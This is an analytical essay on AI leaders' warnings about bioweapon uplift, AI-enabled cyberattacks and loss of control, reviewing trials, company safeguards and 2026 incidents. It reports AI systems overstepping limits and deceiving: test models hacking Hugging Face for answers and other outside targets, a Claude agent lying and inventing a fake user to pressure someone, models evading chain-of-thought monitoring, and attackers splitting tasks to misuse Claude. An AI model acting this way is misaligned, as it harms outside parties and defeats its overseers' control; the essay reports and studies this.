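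The oldest objection to the second premise is that a search engine can provide the same help. The dispute began with a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, in which chatbots took less than an hour to name possible pandemic pathogens and suggest ways to obtain them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the studies that followed. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave them at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. The research institute RAND asked teams to plan attacks and found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI.

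Amodei replies that some of the necessary know-how was never on Google, and that by the end of 2023 models were clearly adding to what a search could find. He writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, also describes AI's help in one such trial as substantial. Participants in that trial worked on stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a weapon, using a model without its usual safeguards.

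*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026), an independent study, supports Amodei on work done at a computer. In it, 57 novices attempted difficult biology problems, some with a time limit of 13 hours. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Most said that the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

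The study was larger than some earlier trials, which had as few as 8 to 10 participants, but only 10 people did the written and multiple-choice tests. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Even so, the gap is large enough to make "it's all on Google" a weak reason to dismiss concerns about current models. The study doesn't show that any of these people could have done the work in a laboratory.

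### Whether novices can do the laboratory work

Someone can know every step of a laboratory procedure and still fail because they lack what researchers call tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. By early 2025 an OpenAI model was outperforming 94 percent of virologists on written troubleshooting questions, but METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, explains that it was unclear whether novices could use that help in a laboratory.

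In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest test of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. Participants had eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the making of a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

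The AI group did have higher completion rates on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't rule out the doubling that Amodei mentions, though a tripling looks unlikely for those models. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

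People who doubt the danger took the result as evidence that tacit knowledge protects us. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, challenged that reading after reviewing the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with a choice of materials, which participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had actually used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The others had often received bad advice from the models. Of the 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded.

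This matters because better models can fix bad advice more easily than they can make up for poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect future trials to find more uplift. The 41 percent figure is probably too high, however, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more able.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), from the same research organization, SecureBio, argues that the word "tacit" covers skills of very different difficulty. It says a novice can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. It accepts that expert judgment is a real barrier, but argues that the simplest route to misuse doesn't need it. SecureBio works on preventing biological catastrophes and also contributed to Zhang's study, so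 much of the evidence for higher risk comes from people already worried about it. Their arguments still need an answer, and the best one would come from repeating the Active Site trial with current models.

Evidence on newer models is thin so far. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* from Reflection, an American AI developer, described a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. The trial compared Reflection's model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found no statistically significant difference. Reflection's laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

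### Materials and motive

An attacker also needs equipment and controlled materials, which a chatbot can't provide. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider obtaining them a significant challenge for novices. The Active Site trial didn't test whether novices could do so, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory.

Amodei responds that the materials are easier to get than they should be. US law doesn't require companies that sell custom DNA to check whether orders contain parts of a pathogen. In one study he cites, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of a dangerous historical virus. He supports mandatory screening as a supplement to safeguards on AI. Chan and colleagues add that AI agents have outperformed the typical expert on a test of evading such screening, so the screening would also have to improve.

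Amodei says the best objection, which he rarely hears, is that people who want to kill at random might not use biology even if they could. A biological attack takes months, may infect the attacker, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. He considers this "very flimsy protection" because terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have been willing to prepare for a long time, and one successful attack would be enough.

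In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently expect obstacles besides laboratory skill to stop many would-be attackers, though a doubled risk would still be very serious.

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five instances, from the previous nine months, of people using its models in ways that could support bioweapons development. These users don't much resemble the disturbed loner in Amodei's essay. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of the cases involved researchers who wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Such research can be legitimate, and Anthropic said intent was hard to determine. The company was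 concerned that research efforts linked to "state actors of concern" routinely got around its access controls, but it didn't treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat from Claude.

This fits Chan and colleagues' view that organized groups can turn information into practical ability more easily than a lone attacker. It doesn't refute Amodei, since his argument is mainly about what more capable models will allow. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the biological cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its most powerful ones, Fable and Mythos. But the cases do suggest that trained people with institutional backing are the more immediate concern, while most trials have tested novices.

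In February 2026, before the Active Site results came out, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI can provide detailed help relevant to biological weapons and lower the expertise barrier, but that there is "substantial uncertainty" about how much it raises the overall risk. They described the evidence of real-world uplift as mixed. They noted that researchers use harmless substitutes in their tests because testing the danger directly could breach security laws or weapons treaties.

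### From warnings to safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards before this evidence was settled. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, with stricter protections than its earlier models had. Testing hadn't definitively shown that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but Anthropic couldn't rule this out and later called the step "a precautionary decision". In his January essay, Amodei was firmer, writing that the decision followed from measurements suggesting substantial uplift.

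The main protection is a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous answers. Anthropic also lists monitoring after the fact, controls on who gets access, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. Amodei says the classifiers account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. He worries that competitors could save money by removing theirs.

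OpenAI took a similar step that summer. It treated ChatGPT Agent and then GPT-5 Thinking as "High" in biological capability, its label for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". The next level, Critical, is for models that could create new pathways to severe harm. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI also called the High rating precautionary and said it lacked "definitive evidence". OpenAI kept that rating for later GPT-5 models that year.

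Anthropic now makes a similar distinction between known and novel weapons. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A "CB-2" model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In mid-2026, Anthropic classified its Mythos 5 model as CB-1 but called the decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In one tabletop study, teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed specialist teams and did about 72 days' work in 16 hours, counting only working days. Anthropic classified the later Mythos 5.1 the same way, again with some uncertainty, and kept the existing biological safeguards for Fable 5.1, the version it released more widely.

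Google DeepMind's first alert came in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk. The company added protections. An early warning is a weaker finding than OpenAI's High rating, because it means only that a model may be approaching a threshold.

Meta's February 2025 policy focuses on whether to release a model. Meta said it would hold back a model that significantly helped someone toward a catastrophic biological attack until it had reduced the risk. It would stop development if the model uniquely enabled such an attack and no safeguard could prevent it. The release decision matters more for open weights than for a chatbot because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI relies on filters for certain biological and chemical questions and considers a model acceptable if it answers fewer than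 one in 20 restricted requests.

### Why executives choose this example

Bioweapons are a vivid example because anyone who remembers Covid can picture a pandemic, while loss of control takes a lot of explaining and sounds like science fiction to many listeners. The wrongdoer is also someone outside the company, so the speaker can describe a terrible use of the product without accusing the company.

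A biology filter, the usual remedy, also suits AI companies because it leaves most of the product unchanged and lets the company decide how strict to make it and who gets an exemption. Anthropic, for example, gives vetted people and organizations direct access to Mythos 5.1 through its trusted access programs. The danger thus gives customers a reason to trust a closed model and to apply to its maker for fuller access. But commercial interest doesn't fully explain Amodei's position, since filters also cost money and frustrate legitimate scientists, and he supports DNA screening, which no AI company would control.

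A more charitable explanation is that executives talk about bioweapons because this is the severe risk they can measure best. Researchers have run at least 11 trials comparing people with and without AI on biological tasks, while no comparable experiment could show how likely someone is to seize a country with AI. The US government also encouraged this work with a 2023 executive order that called for tests of whether AI lowers the barriers to biological weapons. Many people outside the companies share the concern. Bettelheim and Owens describe a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70 percent thought that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or would within two to three years.

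The timing suggests that measurement isn't the whole explanation. Amodei urged senators to focus on biological misuse in July 2023, before OpenAI and RAND had published their trials, and those trials then found little effect. Measurement better explains why companies wrote biological thresholds into their safety rules than why Amodei chose the example. His stated reasons, the possible death toll and the difficulty of defense, are enough to explain his choice and don't depend on trial results.

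Measuring one part of a risk well can also make the whole risk look better understood than it is. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far existing tests are from estimating real-world danger. The trials provide evidence almost entirely on the second premise of Amodei's argument, that AI supplies the skill, and very little on how many people would use that skill to kill.

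## Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks reached the top of Amodei's list of risks only in June 2026, later than bioweapons did. Altman and Hassabis singled out hacking before he did, and over time the attacks they described went from bank fraud to failures of whole power and water systems.

### How hacking moved up

Altman's most specific warning at the Federal Reserve in July 2025 was about fraud. Lichtenberg reports that he said AI had defeated most of the ways people prove who they are, apart from passwords. He was terrified that some banks would still move large sums based on a voiceprint, according to Axios' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI "fraud crisis" targeting consumer accounts* (2025). Fraud on that scale is a serious crime but not a catastrophe. His example of an attack on the financial system, reported in Entrepreneur's *Here’s What ‘Terrifies’ OpenAI’s CEO About Financial Institutions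 Today*, was closer to a catastrophic risk.

KRDO noted that Altman was also backing one of the remedies, the Orb, a tool meant to prove that someone online is a real person. The consumer group Public Citizen accused him of wanting "the credit of a prophet and the profits of a CEO" in *Sam Altman Warns About Fraud Crisis His Own Company Is Helping Unleash*.

Four months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on November 13, described a real case, the state-linked operation against about 30 companies and agencies. The hackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and gave it the job in small, innocent-looking pieces. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes made up passwords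 or presented public information as secret, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Three weeks later, Hassabis said attacks on energy and water systems were "probably almost already happening now", though perhaps not yet with very sophisticated AI, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). Outside the AI companies, several of the former officials and security experts interviewed for Axios' *The Big One* (2026) also pointed to water and electricity.

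Scores on the companies' own tests were also rising quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into practice systems. By November, a newer OpenAI model scored 76 percent. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach "high" cyber capability.

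In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. About 50 organizations got access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. In an interview that month for *Sam's superintelligence New Deal* (Allen and VandeHei, 2026), Altman named cyberattacks and biological attacks as the two most immediate threats from AI.

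On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capability in a coming model, Astra. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). The rating, which no earlier OpenAI model had received, means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 with extra safeguards.

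There is less evidence about Musk's and Zuckerberg's views on cyberattacks. xAI's risk framework covers them, but a company policy doesn't reliably show how much Musk himself worries about them. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that defenders with more computing power could hold off small attackers, but he was discussing misuse in general. His argument applies fairly well to hacking, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. But it holds only if defenders fix flaws about as fast as attackers find them.

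### Why this danger is easier to sell

In June 2026 Anthropic launched one model in two versions. The public version, Fable 5, passes questions about hacking to an older, weaker model, while Mythos 5, which is for approved defenders, answers them itself. Both cost $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) and $50 per million output tokens. A company worried about what hackers could do with such a model therefore has a reason to buy it.

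Anthropic had used the same reasoning in its espionage report. It argued that models hackers can misuse are still worth developing because the same abilities make Claude crucial for defense. Hassabis cited attacks on infrastructure as one reason Google is so focused on cybersecurity.

Almost any organization with software can use a model to help protect itself by checking its code, whereas Anthropic's biology customers are scientists who want to do research, not defend themselves from an attack.

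Limiting access to chosen partners is also more useful against hacking. A software company with early access can repair a product used by billions of people, and everyone who installs the update benefits. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including power and water suppliers, to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In November, the newest Mythos model was still open only to vetted organizations, and it also powered Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

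The warning also has advertising value, because calling a model dangerously good at hacking implies that it is very good at understanding software, which is what many customers pay for. OpenAI's announcement of the critical rating also reported that Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of exploit development. In an interview with Axios (2026) that week, Altman said the next models would be "sobering for everybody". At a preview for important customers, he said Astra would be the first model to invent new things in a way that matters.

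But a company that warns about its own product can lose control over who uses it. On June 12, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, apparently because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, according to Axios. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted.

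Anthropic used that statement to argue that the danger was small. It said the method had found only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. This is compatible with its earlier warnings, since it was describing one narrow bypass and not everything the model could do. Still, its emphasis changed when a cyber risk threatened sales instead of supporting them.

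Anthropic's account of its safeguards had also changed quickly. On June 2 it said it knew of no developer, including itself, with safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. On June 9 it released Fable 5 with safeguards it called robust enough. It had been working on them for months, and outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for all kinds of requests. But Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress toward one in a short trial.

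### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Altman made the best-known version of this charge in April 2026, when he told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that Anthropic's handling of Mythos was "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to building a bomb, threatening to drop it on people and offering them a shelter for $100 million, as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He also suggested that some people use safety to justify keeping AI to a small group, and said OpenAI would lean toward broader releases.

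Altman acknowledged the danger. Earlier that month he had told Allen and VandeHei that a world-shaking cyberattack in 2026 was "totally possible". He objected to what Anthropic did with the warning, but by September OpenAI was doing much the same. It limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access through a program called Daybreak Blue. Altman may have come to see the point of restriction, OpenAI may have found the same marketing useful, or the government's treatment of Anthropic in June may have influenced the decision.

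Journalists have said similar things about Altman. Allen and VandeHei took for granted that he has every reason to hype the technology, because hype helps him raise money. In September, after his "sobering" interview, he gave another in which he called this the best time in the world to start a company. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* observed that neither claim was false and that OpenAI needed people to believe both.

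*Has AI's 'ring of power' now appeared?*, a blog post by precariatmusings, answers the charge of hype by arguing that companies hype products to sell more of them, while Anthropic held Mythos back. It adds that the US Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with bank chiefs about the model. I don't put much weight on either point as proof of the danger, since scarcity can be a sales technique and a company's own claims can alarm officials.

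 Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as the models that replaced it.

Test results provide better evidence of this risk. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated multistep attacks. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic chose which results to report, but the organizations that did the testing have their own reputations to protect.

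Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By late May 2026 the results were as follows:

- Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity.
- Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real and 1,094 (62.4 percent) were as serious as high or critical.
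- Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to the people who maintain the software, who had fixed 75.

The model overrated more than a third of the flaws that reviewers checked, but over a thousand serious ones is still a remarkable number. The fixes are especially good evidence that the flaws were real, because maintainers have little time to spare. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

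The gap between 530 and 75 counts against Zuckerberg's argument about defenders. Anthropic says that many fixes were still in progress and that it had probably missed some, but also that people can't check and repair flaws as fast as the model finds them. Giving defenders more computing power doesn't solve that problem unless AI also takes over the repairs.

This evidence makes it hard to dismiss the claims about capability as marketing, but the claims about catastrophe have less support. Nobody has yet used AI to cause a nationwide blackout, and an attacker who finds a flaw still has to exploit it in a working system, avoid detection and do lasting damage.

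### Attacks by people and attacks by AI

OpenAI's September announcement treats misuse and loss of control as separate routes to severe harm, although speeches about "cyber risk" often merge them. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the line between them is starting to blur as models work alone for longer. For example, if a criminal gives an agent a broad goal and the agent picks a hospital as its target, the attack is partly misuse and partly loss of control.

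Vetting customers can keep criminals from using a model, but it doesn't stop a model from misbehaving in its developer's own tests, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Preventing that requires better training, monitoring and isolation. In a simulation OpenAI built after the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, targeted off-limits systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra did so in none.

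The distinction also matters for the marketing charge. A bank may want a model with strong hacking skills, but it won't want one that hacks people on its own initiative. Amodei's forecast of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, is about the second kind of model. His main example, a rival's failure, was convenient for Anthropic, but he also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at his own company.

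| Forecast | Who and when | Attacker | Period it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A world-shaking cyberattack is "totally possible" | Altman, April 2026 | Not specified | To the end of 2026 | Nearly over, but he said only that it was possible |
| Significant cyber threats that need mitigating | Altman, April 2026 | Not specified | To April 2027 | Arguably borne out |
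| Many other companies will have models like Mythos | Anthropic, June 2026 | People | December 2026 to June 2027 | Period just beginning |
| Current cyber abilities could be in open models | Hassabis, July 2026 | Mainly people | To January 2028 | Too early |
| AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet | Amodei, September 2026 | AI systems | March to September 2027 | Too early |

Anthropic's forecast will be the easiest to check. Astra suggests that at least one rival is close, but the forecast was about "many" companies. In Anthropic's own comparison, an OpenAI cyber model scored 61 percent on a test of simulated attacks and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 percent, but each company's models faced different tasks, so the close scores are weak evidence that the models are equally capable.

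Amodei's forecast is harder to test because it concerns what a swarm of agents could do rather than will do. If September 2027 passes without a botnet, he could reasonably say that safeguards worked or that no sufficiently capable swarm tried.

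## Loss of control over AI systems

Executives use the phrase "losing control" for at least four different dangers, including a botnet run by AI agents. A company can fix some of these much more easily than others.

### Four versions of the danger

The most familiar loss-of-control scenario is a hostile superintelligence that overpowers people because its goals conflict with theirs. Musk seems to be referring to this scenario when he puts the chance of "annihilation" at 20 percent. Amodei also takes it seriously, but he doesn't accept that training will inevitably produce such a system.

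Among the five leaders, only Altman has as a main worry gradual dependence, in which people hand their decisions to AI until they can't take them back. Engineering helps least with this risk because nothing has malfunctioned, and a more reliable model might make it worse.

Hassabis mostly talks about unpredictable agents that do things their designers didn't intend. Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) suggests that the market may limit this danger, since nobody will want to use agents that decide on their own to hack other companies. That may be true of failures that customers notice, but the argument is less reassuring about a developer's own tests, which involve no customers, or about a model that behaves well only while someone is watching.

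In the last version of this risk, AI systems improve themselves faster than people can oversee them. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both made this a central concern in September 2026. Hassabis had mentioned it briefly in July. Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, but he presented that mainly as progress.

Several leaders describe loss of control as a problem that good practice can fix. Hassabis calls technical safety tractable if developers have enough time. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that outside developers would find the flaws in open models, and Musk puts his hopes in training AI to seek the truth. In an interview with the podcaster David Senra on August 23, 2026, Altman similarly argued that companies make AI safer by releasing it, reporting incidents and correcting what goes wrong, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度*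 (2026). This works for mistakes that people can survive and learn from, but a takeover might leave nobody able to correct it.

Altman also told Senra that efforts to prevent loss of control could concentrate power in a few companies or people. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future." He therefore has a reason to be wary of the strictest preventive measures, even though he fears loss of control.

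### A remote danger before 2026

The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, according to ABC7. But until 2026, most of the five leaders treated a takeover as a real but distant possibility. Altman said in July 2025 that a takeover felt very unlikely. That same week, he told the podcaster Theo Von, "No one knows what happens next" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*).

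The bluntest dismissals came from Meta. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", and told The Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that they were "complete B.S." He argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that people imagine it does because they project human nature onto machines. LeCun spoke as a scientist, not for Meta's management, but Zuckerberg's phrase "science fiction scenarios" is consistent with his view.

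The leading companies also gave little support to slowing down, although Musk signed the 2023 letter that asked for a pause. Altman complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Forkast. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying those models' alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough that extra time would be worthwhile.

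### AI research by AI, and an attack nobody ordered

OpenAI published figures in September 2026 on AI's share of its research work. Kahn reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labor. The company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher, which would choose its own questions, by March 2028.

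Those 3.1 workdays measure effort, not how much faster the research is going. People still set the priorities, and agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours. But OpenAI also admitted that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

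In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible.

The incident mattered to the debate because it was harder to dismiss as contrived than a lab experiment.

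### Altman's and Amodei's accounts of the incident

In his brief first statement, Altman wrote, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). He accepted that the incident was OpenAI's but described it as a security problem. In a longer account, OpenAI added that it expected such incidents to become more common as models with strong hacking skills spread.

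Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters two days later that the incident was "indicative of just the moment that we're in". He also said it highlighted how good the models were at cybersecurity, and that defenders should have access to them (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had ended its account by inviting defenders to apply for access. Some observers suspected that the company had staged it all, but Forlini found no evidence of that, and news reports suggested that the incident had alarmed OpenAI's own safety teams. According to Fortune (2026), executives elsewhere in the industry wanted OpenAI to release more detail, and an OpenAI spokesperson promised a technical report on what the company called "an important moment for AI safety".

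On a podcast soon afterward, Altman called the episode "an extremely sci-fi cyber incident" and the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", Forkast reports. He said OpenAI might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden". He described the danger mainly as a capability the outside world wasn't ready for, and put less weight on why the models had misbehaved.

In early September, Altman declined to base the case for caution on the attack. He told Axios (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026) that the reason for caution wasn't "one incident that people can project all sorts of things onto", and cited the speed of progress instead. He said the industry was "sailing in unknown waters", but also that he didn't want to "go too doomer" and that things had gone better so far than people had expected. Nine days later, he called the attack OpenAI's biggest wake-up call.

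Amodei based much more of his argument on the incident. He wrote on September 12 that the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group's success and attacking targets unrelated to their task. He considered misalignment the main problem and attributed the modest damage to the agents' limited ability. He thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, and wrote that every frontier AI company should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them" (OAI-HF is his abbreviation for the incident).

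Altman treats the incident as OpenAI's, but also as a sign of how capable all such models are becoming. Amodei treats it as evidence that the whole industry's methods for aligning models are inadequate. That is generous to a rival, but it also supports his plan for industry-wide pacing, and he mentions similar incidents at Anthropic in only a clause.

Those incidents support his claim. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had hacked into three other organizations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to ABC7. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent lied to a person who stood in its way and created a fake user to pressure them.

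Other commentators focus on the companies' own decisions. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that the word "rogue" treats software like a person and obscures important issues such as disclosure. Moody notes that OpenAI apparently knew for months that its agents had taken over an old German wiki before the public heard about it. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, points out that the models were still pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could shut them down.

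Jackson is right that the incident wasn't a takeover, but an AI can do serious damage without goals of its own. Persistent pursuit of someone else's goal was enough here. OpenAI had also relaxed the models' usual refusals for the test, which helps explain why they hacked at all, but not why they targeted a company outside the exercise.

### "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki published his essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) on September 6, between Altman's interview with Axios and Amodei's call for a slowdown. He writes that internal results give him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. If development stays on its present path, he expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, from systems that "increasingly drive their own development". He says the moment "calls for extreme caution"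 and worries that nobody is prepared.

His reasons are mostly technical. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed" because developers repeat a simple optimization step using an enormous amount of computing power, then study the result much as neuroscientists study a brain. He thinks that in the long run, it is more important for an AI to hold to good principles in unfamiliar or adversarial situations than to try to do the task it has been given.

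Pachocki finds weaknesses in both of the main ways of training such principles. Developers can reward a model for good behavior, but that behavior may not carry over to situations that training didn't cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of other values they had learned. Developers can also train a model on examples of good conduct, but if they then push it hard toward difficult goals, it may learn to produce good-sounding justifications for whatever gets results.

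Companies therefore need a way to catch what training misses, and Pachocki thinks OpenAI's main method is getting weaker. OpenAI monitors the chain of thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes out as it works. It avoids rewarding or punishing these steps, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in them. But newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Newer models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

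He asks for three interventions beyond OpenAI's own work:

- Mandatory safety standards for continued development, which would grow out of the companies' voluntary frameworks. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.
- Voluntary slowdowns, which he hopes will become commonplace until shared standards exist. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".
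- International coordination on AI development, as a top priority for governments.

He also says OpenAI will withhold further scaling by itself if necessary, but he doesn't say what finding would trigger that.

The essay goes further than most executives' warnings because Pachocki names the tool that is failing and says his own company, OpenAI, depends on it. Mowshowitz called it "an excellent warning" in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026). But Pachocki also writes that OpenAI is focusing its research on recursive self-improvement because he believes that is the only way to stay at the frontier. Mowshowitz points out that researchers can steer progress and have so far steered it toward self-improvement.

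Kahn sees a circular argument in the essay, because Pachocki proposes more powerful AI as a defense against dangerous AI and calls this the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly. I don't think this is strictly circular, since a well-aligned model could protect people from a badly aligned one. But developers would have to know whether the model they built is well aligned, and Pachocki explains in the same essay why that is becoming harder to tell.

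The Chinese commentary outlet Dixian Siwei (2026), in *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住*, raises the same problem and adds that the phrase "grown, not designed" lets developers avoid responsibility. People choose the data and the training objective, and they can switch the training off. The outlet has a national interest in opposing a slowdown, which it fears would keep China from catching up, but its point about responsibility is fair. Pachocki partly concedes it when he writes that "we all need to make a conscious choice on how to proceed", though elsewhere he calls self-improvement the "natural conclusion" of technological progress.

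### Christiano, Hinton and the question of likelihood

Paul Christiano gave a much more specific warning on November 9, 2026, when he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano developed the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers while at OpenAI, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

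He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and "call[ing] the shots", so that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He thought many people would probably die.

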